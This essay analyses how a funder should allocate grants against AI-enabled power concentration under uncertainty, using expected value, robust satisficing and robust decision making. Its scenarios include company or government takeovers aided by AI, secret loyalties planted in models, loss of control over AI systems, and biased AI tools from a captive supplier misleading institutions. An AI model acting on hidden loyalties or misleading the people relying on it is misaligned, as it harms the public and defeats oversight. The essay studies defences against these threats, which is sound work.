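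Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have the same problem. 80,000 Hours reports that several heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years. It also cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047 and a 50% chance that it could automate all human *occupations* by 2116. Averaging the two dates gives about 2081, which is not an estimate for either question. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the questions strongly influenced the answers.

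Averaging forecasts makes sense once they all cover the same event, place and deadline, and make the same assumptions about policy. For example, a funder could ask its advisers how likely it is that one developer will be more than a year ahead of every rival by the end of 2030, if no new law prevents it. The funder could then ask who would control that developer's systems, which matters more for choosing a safeguard and can't be inferred from a forecast of arrival dates.

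### What the events of 2026 suggest

Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to a small set of customers and to partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, who could use the model to repair their defences. The decision was probably sensible, but it let one company choose who would be protected first, which is some evidence for the company-led scenario. Open models are evidence against that scenario. The Government Office for Science notes that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 that had cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and that China has since taken the lead in models anyone can download.

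The clearest test of strength between a government and a developer was a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026) reports that President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's products immediately, and that OpenAI stepped in to supply the Pentagon. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label the US had previously kept for firms with links to its adversaries.

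The courts ruled partly for Anthropic and partly for the Pentagon. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic, including the order barring military contractors from unrelated business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court upheld the military's exclusion of the company. One of the three judges dissented. Anthropic was considering its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

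Someone worried about the government will notice that the executive punished a company for limiting surveillance and quickly found a replacement. Someone worried about companies will agree with the Pentagon official, quoted in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business* (Gold, 2026), who objected to a vendor trying to "insert itself into the chain of command". Someone more optimistic will notice that a company refused the president, a judge partly protected it, and Microsoft kept offering Claude to its other customers.

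An event should change a funder's probabilities only if it was more likely on the way to one scenario than another. Suppose the funder who started at 60% company-led, 20% government-led and 20% gradual thinks the dispute was twice as likely on the way to a government takeover as on the way to either alternative. It then doubles the weight on that scenario and rescales, which gives 50%, 33% and 17%. Oversight of AI companies is now worth 3.8 points and AI tools for legislatures, courts and the press are worth 4.2, so the funder switches its grant to the tools. It would have kept funding oversight if it had thought the dispute was only one and a half times as likely, and nobody can tell those two ratios apart from two court rulings.

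### Which probabilities to use

Some of these judgements are reliable enough to act on. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, and its Open Frontier scenario describes what would have to happen for that to be wrong. A funder can therefore assume that safeguards aimed at a handful of developers will stay relevant for the next few years. It can also treat an executive takeover of a mature democracy as more likely than a purely military one, at least while most soldiers are human. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are useful only as a wide range. A grant that helps only if advanced AI arrives in 2029 is risky, and so is one that needs 20 years to work.

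Any estimate of the ratio of company risk to government risk is little better than a guess, as are estimates of the total chance of a takeover, the gradual scenario's share of the risk, and the chance of an abrupt acceleration. Davidson names both threats without dividing the risk between them, and the Delphi study doesn't separate them at all. A funder could reasonably believe that a company takeover is three times as likely as a government one, equally likely, or half as likely. With the gradual scenario held at 20%, the safeguard with the highest expected value is oversight of AI companies at a ratio of three; AI tools for legislatures, courts and the press at a ratio of one; and limits on government at a ratio of one half.

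## Should a philanthropist ever give up expected value for robustness?

Suppose a funder cannot tell whether a company takeover is three times as likely as a government one, equally likely, or half as likely. It might look for a grant that does well enough in all three cases instead of the best one. This choice can mean giving up expected value. But several of the usual arguments for robustness only support estimating expected value more carefully.

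### Vague probabilities

The evidence doesn't settle the probabilities in climate policy either. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes the philosopher John Broome's advice to "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded." He tells policymakers to use their best guesses for the probabilities.

Leonard Savage gave a reason to think that vagueness is no obstacle. Someone who is unsure which probability is right can give each candidate a weight, and the weights produce a single probability. Suppose the funder holds the gradual scenario at 20% and gives equal weight to the three ratios of company to government risk. The expected values of the four grants are:

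| Grant | Three to one | Equal | One to two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oversight of AI companies | 5.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| B. Limits on government | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| C. AI tools for legislatures, courts and press | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| D. Whistleblower protection | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The averaged probabilities are 42% for a company takeover and 38% for a government one, and C is the best grant. The equal weights are a guess, but C stays best as long as the averaged probability of a company takeover is between about 35% and 51%.

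Many people don't treat vague probabilities this way. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 by drawing a ball of the winning colour, and many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether that colour is red or black. They seem to think that the second urn gives each colour less than a 50% chance, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. Decision theorists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion.

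An ambiguity-averse funder choosing between B and D might take D, which is worth 3 points at every ratio, even though B averages slightly more. A good reply in defence of expected value is that a player who flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has exactly a 50% chance of winning with either urn, whatever the unknown one contains.

### Caution about one's own contribution

A cautious donor may dislike uncertainty about how the world will turn out, or about how much good they will personally do. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that these two kinds of caution can lead to different choices.

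In one of their examples, a fair coin decides whether the world is worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails) without the donor's help. A steady grant adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. A targeted grant adds nothing on heads and, say, 21 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. The targeted grant is better for the world, because an even chance of 10 or 21 is better than an even chance of 10 or 20. But it achieves nothing half the time, so a donor who wants to be sure of having helped may refuse it. If that donor scores their contribution by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion, they will prefer the steady grant until the targeted one adds 40 on tails.

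The harm is easier to see with two funders. Suppose that a company takeover and a government takeover are the only scenarios and are equally likely, and that each funder can make one grant:

- Loyalty audits remove 10 points of risk in the company-led scenario and none in the other.
- Dividing command over military robots removes 10 points in the government-led scenario and none in the other.
- A disclosure scheme removes 4 points in either.

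The audits and the divided command are each worth 5 points in expectation, and disclosure is worth 4. A funder unwilling to risk achieving nothing chooses disclosure and gives up a point in expectation. If both funders do this, together they remove 8 points. If one had paid for audits and the other for divided command, they would have removed 10 points whichever scenario occurred, 2 more than they did by hedging.

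Greaves and colleagues find the same problem with ambiguity aversion. Two donors bet on Ellsberg's urns, one on black and the other on red. A win saves 10 lives with the urn whose mix of colors is known, and slightly more with the urn whose mix is unknown. If both donors use the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to save the larger number. Ambiguity-averse donors both choose the known urn and save fewer lives.

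Even a donor who dislikes ambiguity about the world may have no reason to hedge. Greaves and colleagues imagine a woman who can befriend either of two parties before an election, and who will later influence the winner in proportion to the friendship. Splitting her effort gives her the same influence whoever wins. But if she dislikes uncertainty about the country's future, she should probably befriend only the party that would govern worse. If the company-led scenario carries by far the highest risk without a grant, as in the earlier maximin example, the same reasoning favours spending on that scenario. Reducing the risk by 3 points in each scenario would make the grant's effect the same in all of them, but would leave their risks as unequal as before.

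Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting to make a difference isn't pure benevolence, but they don't say it is immoral, and it may make a donor's life more meaningful. A foundation whose board expects a visible success every year has a practical reason to hedge, though it should count the lost impact as a downside.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that avoiding risk and avoiding ambiguity can each provide good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. Risk aversion about the world has little effect on the grants considered here, because they change the chance of a single bad outcome. If power either ends up concentrated or doesn't, even a very risk-averse funder wants the lowest overall chance that it does. Risk aversion would matter to a funder who considers a lone dictator much worse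 than a broad oligarchy. Ambiguity aversion matters in both cases, because the overall chance is in dispute.

### The optimizer's curse

The highest of several rough estimates is probably too high, because choosing the highest selects for errors in the grant's favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average. Oversight's estimated payoff of 10 against a company takeover may be too high for this reason.

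Suppose three grants are equally good and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the grant with the highest estimate will look 1.7 points better than it is, because the expected overestimate with three equal options is 0.85 standard deviations. With 30 options, the expected overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

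The optimizer's curse weakens when some grants are much better than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which replaces wrong figures in their original paper, covers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If neighbouring values differ by one standard deviation of the estimation error, choosing the option with the highest estimate finds the best one 73% of the time and overstates the chosen option's value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper gave 0.22). If they differ by three standard deviations, the success rate rises to 98% and the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

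Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected of such a grant before analysing it. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves:

*corrected estimate = prior average + k × (estimate − prior average)*

*k = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of the error)*

Suppose grants in this field are worth 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. At 60/20/20, oversight (A) had an expected value of 5.4 and AI tools (C) had 4.2. If the error in A's estimate has a standard deviation of 3 and the error in C's has one of 1, then k is 4/13 for A and 4/5 for C. The corrected estimates are 3.7 for A and 4.0 for C, so the funder should switch to AI tools. If both errors had a standard deviation of 1, A's corrected estimate would still be higher, at 4.9 compared with 4.0 for C.

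So the correction can change the choice when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises this worry about comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are far less uncertain. The same worry applies within AI safety, since a funder may know much more about whistleblower laws than about loyalty audits.

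None of this gives up expected value, because the funder still chooses the option with the highest corrected estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic without making the decision a bad one. The hard part is finding a prior. The funder has almost no earlier programmes to draw on, so its 3-point average is another guess.

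### An opponent who chooses the route

The coin in Greaves and colleagues' example lands the same way whatever the donor funds, but someone seeking power can see which routes are defended and choose another. Ambiguity aversion would make more sense in an urn bet if a hostile dealer filled the unknown urn after hearing which colour the player chose.

Suppose there are two routes to a takeover, one through a company and one through the government, and each would succeed 50% of the time. The funder has ten units of money, and each unit lowers the chance of success on one route by 4 points. If x units go to the company route, the chances are:

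- Company route: 50 − 4x
- Government route: 50 − 4(10 − x) = 10 + 4x

An opponent who can use either route will choose the one more likely to succeed. Putting all ten units into the company route cuts its chance of success to 10%, but the opponent can then use the government route, which still has a 50% chance. An even split leaves each route with a 30% chance, and no other division does better. The funder's prior odds don't matter, because the opponent chooses after seeing the defences.

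The odds matter if the route is fixed in advance. If there is a 70% chance that it will be the company route, putting all the funding into guarding that route leaves an overall risk of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%, compared with 30% for an even split. Concentrating the funding is therefore the better choice here, although it is worse than the split against an opponent who can switch routes.

A funder may not know which kind of threat it faces. Let f be the probability that the opponent can switch routes freely, and suppose the route is otherwise fixed at the same 70/30 odds. Spending everything on the company route leaves a risk of 50f + 22(1 − f) percent, which is below the split's 30% only if f is less than 2/7, or about 29%. In this example, a moderate chance of a flexible opponent is enough to justify the split.

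This argument doesn't require giving up expected value either, only correcting the probabilities. The usual formula gives each scenario the same probability p(s) whatever the funder chooses, but against an opponent the funder should use the probability of each scenario *given the grant*. The even split then has the highest expected value.

The argument can also support spending nearly everything on one route, because the aim is to make the opponent's easiest route as hard as possible. If the company route started at 70% and the government route at 35%, the best division would put about 9.4 of the ten units against the company route and leave both at 32.5%. If both started at 50%, but a unit spent against the government route lowered its chance by only 1 point, the funder should put eight units there, even though each does less good, and leave both routes at 42%.

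The gradual scenario has no such opponent. Firms that replace workers with AI are trying to cut costs, so funding better tax policy won't lead them to attempt a military coup instead. The funder should treat that scenario's probability much as it would treat the probability of bad weather, at least until some group starts deliberately exploiting the shift from workers to AI.

The argument also fails if the opponent has access to only one route. A chief executive may be able to plant a secret loyalty in a model but not to command the army. If the company route is the only threat, an even split leaves a 30% risk, while a full bet on that route leaves 10%. If a company leader and a president each try their own route independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with an even split and 55% with a full bet on either route. Splitting is still better in that case, but by much less than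 against one opponent who can switch routes.

Real actors are probably somewhere in between. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in early 2026, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. That was a procurement dispute, not a coup, but it shows how easily a determined customer can get around a restriction that only one company maintains. Switching suppliers is much easier than switching from a corporate plot to a military one, so the strategic argument is strongest for safeguards that block close substitutes.

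### Cluelessness

Correcting the estimates helps only if the funder has some idea what to correct. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves starts from the fact that nobody can predict most of an action's consequences, and distinguishes simple sources of this problem from complex ones.

In a simple case, a funder has no more reason to expect a grant's unforeseen effects to be good than bad. A grant to a whistleblower charity changes who meets whom, and so which people are born decades later. One of them might become a tyrant, but a tyrant might just as easily be born if the funder keeps its money. Greaves argues that the funder can treat these possibilities as equally likely, so they pose no problem for its decision.

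In a complex case, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Government oversight of AI companies is such a case, because it restrains executives but strengthens officials. The payoff of −4 for oversight in the government-led scenario is one estimate of the danger, and another careful analyst might choose −1 or −12. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

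Robust grants also have unforeseen effects, so cluelessness does not by itself favour them. D's payoff of 3 in every scenario leaves out the possibility that a whistleblower leaks a dangerous model to a hostile state. Cluelessness is a more serious problem for Savage's method of combining several candidate probabilities into one. If nothing justifies equal weights over any others, the funder may conclude that its evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Oversight is better than AI tools at one end of the range and worse at the other, so expected value can no longer rank them.

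### Good enough under most probabilities

A funder can still choose in such cases by using robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, explain this as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Suppose the funder wants an expected value of at least 3.5 points. C meets this standard at all three ratios, A and B each meet it at one, and D meets it at none, so the funder chooses C.

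Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to approval voting, with each candidate probability as a voter who approves of every option that is good enough. The option with the most approvals wins. Under an older rule, Starr's domain criterion, each voter backs only its favourite, so A, B and C would get one vote each. They prefer approval voting partly because similar options don't split the vote. In their climate example, 60% of voters prefer a policy that combines a tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone adds a second version of the combined policy and its supporters split equally between the two, the tax alone wins with 40%. With approval voting, most of those supporters could back both versions.

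The result depends heavily on what score the funder counts as good enough. If the funder lowers its standard to 3 points, D ties with C. If it raises the standard to 4.5, A and B get one approval each and C gets none. Mogensen and Thorstad found nothing in the robust decision making literature that specifies how small a regret must be to count as small.

Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that robust satisficing relies on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid. To say that an option does well in "most" scenarios, the funder has to count them, and counting each one once works like giving them equal probability. As with equal weighting, splitting a scenario in two can then change the result. They suggest the funder might avoid this problem by counting probability estimates instead of scenarios. Exactly one scenario will occur, but perhaps no single estimate is correct, in which case the share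 of estimates that favour an option isn't a probability. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, particularly since supporters of robust decision making often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist.

Suppose the funder puts 70% weight on the three-to-one ratio and 15% on each of the others. Expected value now favours A over C, by 4.28 to 4.12. A robust satisficer with a standard of 3.5 still chooses C, giving up 0.16 points of expected value. That loss is much smaller than the likely error in any of the payoffs, and correcting for the optimizer's curse could easily reverse the ranking. If the funder knew that three to one was right, choosing C would sacrifice 1.2 points, which would be hard to justify to anyone who cared about the result.

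Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish what makes a choice right (a criterion of rightness) from a method that helps people choose well in practice (a decision procedure). A funder can keep expected value as its criterion and use robust satisficing to spot grants that look good only under one adviser's probabilities. There is little direct evidence that this procedure improves long-term decisions, because the outcomes of those decisions aren't known yet.

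Making robustness the criterion is a much bigger step. The funder would have to prefer C even after correcting its payoffs for selection, accounting for how its grants change the probabilities, and choosing weights it was willing to defend. Either ambiguity aversion about the world or the view that no set of weights is defensible could justify that preference. Wanting to be sure of having helped could not justify it, at least for a donor who cares only about results.

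## How does robust decision making work without agreed probabilities?

A robust satisficer compares a fixed list of grants under several sets of probabilities and keeps one that is good enough under most of them. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts also try to improve the options. They test each one in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and redesign it, all before anyone has agreed how likely those futures are.

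Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out the method at RAND for policies whose effects last 30 years or more. Long-range forecasts had a poor record by then. Most people had not expected the Cold War to end suddenly and peacefully, for example. Because a policy tuned to one best guess can fail badly when the guess is wrong, Lempert and colleagues looked for actions that would hold up across many possible futures. People already do this informally. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, US officials tested one another's plans with "what if" questions. But people lose track when there are many possibilities, and they tend to overlook the inconvenient ones. A computer can work through thousands, including those that people overlook.

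Without agreed probabilities, RDM uses a model only to work out what would follow from a given set of assumptions, so analysts can run several models that contradict one another. Modellers at RAND took a similar view in 1982, when sceptical colleagues challenged them to predict the Falklands war with their combat simulations while the British fleet was still sailing there. They declined, saying that their models gave insight and not predictions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes RDM's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

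### One grant in 24 futures

RAND presents RDM as a loop. Analysts and decision makers frame the decision, evaluate a strategy across many futures, look for its vulnerabilities and compare the trade-offs, then go round again with better options. Lempert and colleagues frame the decision under four headings, abbreviated XLRM. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a funder wants to test grant C, the AI tools for legislatures, courts and the press:

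- Uncertainties (X) are things the funder cannot control. Here they are the transition scenario, whether the institutions have two years to learn the tools before they need them, whether officials and companies obey the institutions' decisions, and whether the supplier of the tools is independent of whoever is gaining power.
- Levers (L) are the available actions, which at this stage means grant C alone.
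- Relationships (R) connect actions and uncertainties to results. C starts with its usual payoffs of 5, 4 and 2 in the company-led, government-led and gradual scenarios. Too little time halves the payoff, and so does disobedience. A captive supplier, meaning one that is not independent, takes off 3 points because its biased tools mislead the people relying on them, as the AI advisers in the Apex story did.
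- Measures (M) are the standards for judging results. The funder wants C to remove at least 1 percentage point of risk.

A future is one complete set of assumptions. Three scenarios and three yes/no questions give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 of them, with these payoffs:

| Supplier | Time and obedience | Company-led | Government-led | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Both | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Independent | Only one (two futures in each column) | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
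| Independent | Neither | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Captive | Both | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Captive | Only one (two futures in each column) | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Captive | Neither | −1.75 | −2 | −2.5 |

C misses the 1-point standard in 11 of the 24 futures. One common measure of robustness is the share of futures in which an option meets a standard. Another is regret, the option's shortfall from the best option in the same future.

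The next step is scenario discovery, the search for a simple description of the futures in which an option fails. Two numbers show how good a description is:

*coverage = failures that fit the description / all failures*

*density = failures that fit the description / all futures that fit the description*

Coverage is the share of all failures that a description fits, and density is the share of the futures it fits that are failures. "The supplier is captive" fits 12 futures, including 10 of the 11 failures, so its coverage is 91% and its density is 83%. Adding "and the institutions lack time" leaves six futures, all of them failures, which raises density to 100% but lowers coverage to 55%. "The transition is gradual" does worse on both measures than the captive supplier alone, with coverage of 45% and density of 63%. So the funder learns that C depends less on which transition occurs than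 on who supplies the tools, a factor that the original table of twelve payoffs did not include.

This pattern is easy to spot among 24 futures. When there are thousands, analysts use software to search for descriptions of such patterns, and they prefer short ones that decision makers can understand and argue about.

Suppose the funder now revises the grant to pay for tools from several suppliers and for models that the institutions run themselves. This costs more, so the money reaches fewer institutions and every benefit falls by a fifth, but a captive supplier no longer does any damage. The revised grant misses the standard in 8 futures instead of 11, and its worst payoff is 0.4 instead of −2.5. Its largest regret compared with the original is 1 point, while the original's compared with the revision is 2.9 points.

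A second search finds a different weakness, the gradual scenario. The revised grant fails in six of that scenario's eight futures, a density of 75%. Those six are among eight failures in total, so coverage is also 75%. Another round might add a measure aimed at that scenario.

The funder needs only one probability to choose between the two versions, the chance of a captive supplier. If the other uncertainties get equal weight, the revision has the higher average payoff when that chance is above about 14%, but it meets the 1-point standard more often only when the chance is above 33%. A funder who puts the chance at 20% therefore has to decide whether "robust" means a higher average payoff or meeting the standard more often. *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests* (2020), a study of river basins with many competing water users,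 warns that the choice of definition affects users differently, and that lumping them into broad groups can hide this.

The number of failures also depends on how the analyst divides up the futures, a problem Mogensen and Thorstad raised about robust satisficing. This is less of a problem when analysts use scenario discovery to find the futures in which a grant fails than when they treat the failure count as a probability of failure.

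Lempert and colleagues repeated the process several times in their demonstration, which concerned economic growth and the environment over the coming century. They judged policies by four sets of values. No fixed policy was robust, whether it left environmental effort as it was, raised it slightly or launched a crash programme. They then tried ten-year targets, with policies that governments would adjust each year, and arrived at a version that eased off when meeting the targets cost too much. Next, they asked a group of colleagues to invent surprises and tested the policy against those. It still did badly in a few futures, which they described so that decision makers would know the risks of adopting it.

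### The Colorado River

Water planners have used RDM on a much larger scale. The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres. Demand is rising, and climate change has made past flows a poor guide to future ones. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river, which manage it together, began a study with a 50-year planning horizon. The Bureau chose RDM for the parts of the study that looked for weaknesses and tested remedies.

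The planners combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from historical records, evidence about the ancient climate and climate models. For each future, the planners simulated the rivers and 12 reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. One of the two main standards was that flow from the upper states to the lower ones should average 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The other was that the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, should stay above 1,000 feet.

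Scenario discovery reduced thousands of bad outcomes to a short description. The lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The states' 1922 agreement shares out 15 million acre-feet a year, so the first condition means the river carries less than the states have promised one another. Similar conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so doubting the climate models was no reason to dismiss the danger.

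The planners then tested packages of conservation, wastewater reuse, desalination and other measures. They prioritized reliable supply in one package and the environment in another. A third package combined all the measures from both, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. Funders whose advisers fear different kinds of takeover could likewise start with the safeguards that all the advisers recommend.

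Reclamation is taking a similar approach to the rules that will govern the river after 2026. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) reports that the bureau is combining four ways of projecting river flow, none of them clearly the best, into a "super ensemble" of 400 sequences. It wants to find the conditions that lead to bad results, and does not expect the sequences to predict the future or include every possibility.

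A funder of AI safeguards might not have the same success. Reclamation had an established model of the river and long records of its flow, and the states broadly agreed on what a shortage was. The funder in the 24-future example had to invent the relationships in its model.

### Info-gap theory

RAND lists info-gap theory alongside RDM as a method for deep uncertainty. Its inventor, Yakov Ben-Haim, also co-wrote the account of robust satisficing described earlier. An info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an option stopped meeting a requirement:

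*robustness of c = the largest h for which c meets the requirement in every case within h of the best estimate*

In the earlier estimate, the company-led scenario is 60% likely and the other two share the rest. If a safeguard must have an expected value of at least 3.5 points, oversight of AI companies (A) qualifies as long as the company-led scenario is at least about 43% likely, so the estimate can be 17 percentage points too high. AI tools (C) qualify down to 25%, which allows an error of 35 points, so C is more robust. If the requirement is 4 points, A is more robust, because it tolerates an error of 12 points and C tolerates only 10.

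The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has called info-gap "voodoo decision theory". Under severe uncertainty the best estimate is likely to be badly wrong, and he sees little use in testing an option mainly near a bad estimate. He also argues that info-gap is a version of maximin. Ben-Haim replies that it looks for an adequate result, not the best of the worst cases. Sniedovich's objection to the starting estimate is more serious for a funder. The 60% was invented, and an adviser who began at 35% would find that neither grant meets the 4-point requirement. Info-gap is useful for showing how wrong a funder's favourite estimate can be before an option misses the requirement, much as the earlier threshold calculations did. It is a poor way to explore a range of views with no agreed centre. RDM is better for that because the analyst can cover the whole range.

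### A pilot for AI crises

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues for using RDM in AI policy. Plans built on a forecast tend to fail because the parties either cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or agree and are unprepared when events go differently. People who disagree about the risks can still tell one another what they would do if a particular event occurred. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file such plans for a shared list of scenarios. Officials could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis, and might require developers to post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

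Mengesha also led *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, an August 2026 pilot that applies some principles of RDM to four threats: power concentration, loss of control over AI systems, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. Its aim is to identify what a government would need to be able to do whichever crisis came. Britain's experience before COVID-19 illustrates the need for this approach. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not account for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms.

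The team chose its scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. It described each threat with three yes/no features and looked for a scenario to fit every combination, taking the most severe if several fitted. For power concentration, the features were intent, legitimate authority and the AI's autonomy, as described earlier. Four threats with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 (one chart shows 29). The team chose the features in advance to avoid a mistake in older US emergency planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios concerned terrorism.

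A capability, in the pilot, is something a government can do to a particular target, such as containing the deployment of an AI system. The team listed 65 and rated 13, each at most twice. For every capability in every scenario, raters answered three yes/no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government put it together in time without preparing in advance?
- Would the response fail without it because nothing could take its place?

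They then scored effectiveness and externalities from 1 to 3. The effectiveness scale ran from no noticeable difference to a major change in the course of the crisis. The externalities scale measured the harm done by the action itself, from only the money and effort spent to damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were barely at risk.

Timing complicates these ratings because cutting off a model, for example, is more useful before it has spread. Raters therefore divided each scenario into moments and judged a capability at the first moment when it was needed, a government would know and agree to use it, and the action could reach its target. To judge each capability on its own, they assumed that the capabilities needed to prepare for it were missing and the ones needed to follow it up were in place.

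The pilot applies five decision rules to the ratings. Each measures the share of scenarios in which a capability passes:

| Rule | A capability passes if it... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | meets a need, works at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | works at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | works at least partly and has no substitute |
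| Worst-case | passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human survival |

Some of these names are misleading. Under the load-bearing rule, which the text also calls "minimax", a government should hold whatever it cannot replace, so that no single gap ruins the response. The textbook minimax rules instead compare worst payoffs or largest regrets. The no-regret rule doesn't involve calculating regret, and it allows harm at the middle level of the scale.

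Institutional mobilisation (getting the relevant bodies to act) and joint action with other countries scored highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing deployment came first with 0.32 and mobilisation scored just 0.04. Coordination seems to help a little in many crises, while containment resolves a smaller number of them.

The ratings also suggest that governments are badly prepared for power concentration. Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 57% for power concentration and 62% for loss of control, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber attacks. Existing health and security agencies can do some of the work in a biological or cyber crisis, but there are no equivalent agencies for power concentration.

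In one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the capabilities was indispensable, while in some loss-of-control scenarios 12 out of 13 were. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* offers two explanations. The team rated only a fifth of its list, so it may have missed the capabilities that would help, or an emergency response may not be able to solve the problem. The second explanation seems plausible for a race that someone simply wins, because there may be no attack to repel and no runaway system to contain. If it is right, a funder worried about that outcome would have to support safeguards that work beforehand, such as sharing access to the strongest systems.

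### How far to trust the ratings

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* rightly presents its ratings as illustrations and its ranking as tentative. If all 28 scenarios count, mobilisation's score of 0.04 under the decisive-only rule represents one scenario, and containment's 0.32 represents nine. A single changed rating could double mobilisation's score. The worst-case results rest on even fewer ratings, because only seven scenarios threaten human survival.

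Mengesha's team hopes that a ranking that stays the same under most rules would let a government act before settling its attitude to risk. But the rules overlap, which makes some of the agreement automatic. Any capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule there, and any that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing rule. The five rankings also come from the same few ratings, so they are not independent evidence. Testing whether the order holds with a new set of raters would be more informative.

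The paper acknowledges that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. Suppose the library has eight power-concentration scenarios and 20 others. Capability P passes a rule in six of the eight and two of the 20, while capability Q passes in two of the eight and 12 of the 20. Across all 28 scenarios, P scores 29% and Q scores 50%. A funder concerned only with power concentration should rank P first, because P scores 75% on those eight scenarios and Q scores 25%. The pilot shows separate results for each threat, and such a funder should use those.

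The eight power-concentration combinations still contain a less obvious weighting. None of the three features shows whether the person seeking power runs a company or a government, yet that difference determined whether grants A and B did good or harm in the earlier table. Two teams could fill the same eight combinations, one mostly with chief executives and the other mostly with presidents, and reach opposite conclusions about government powers.

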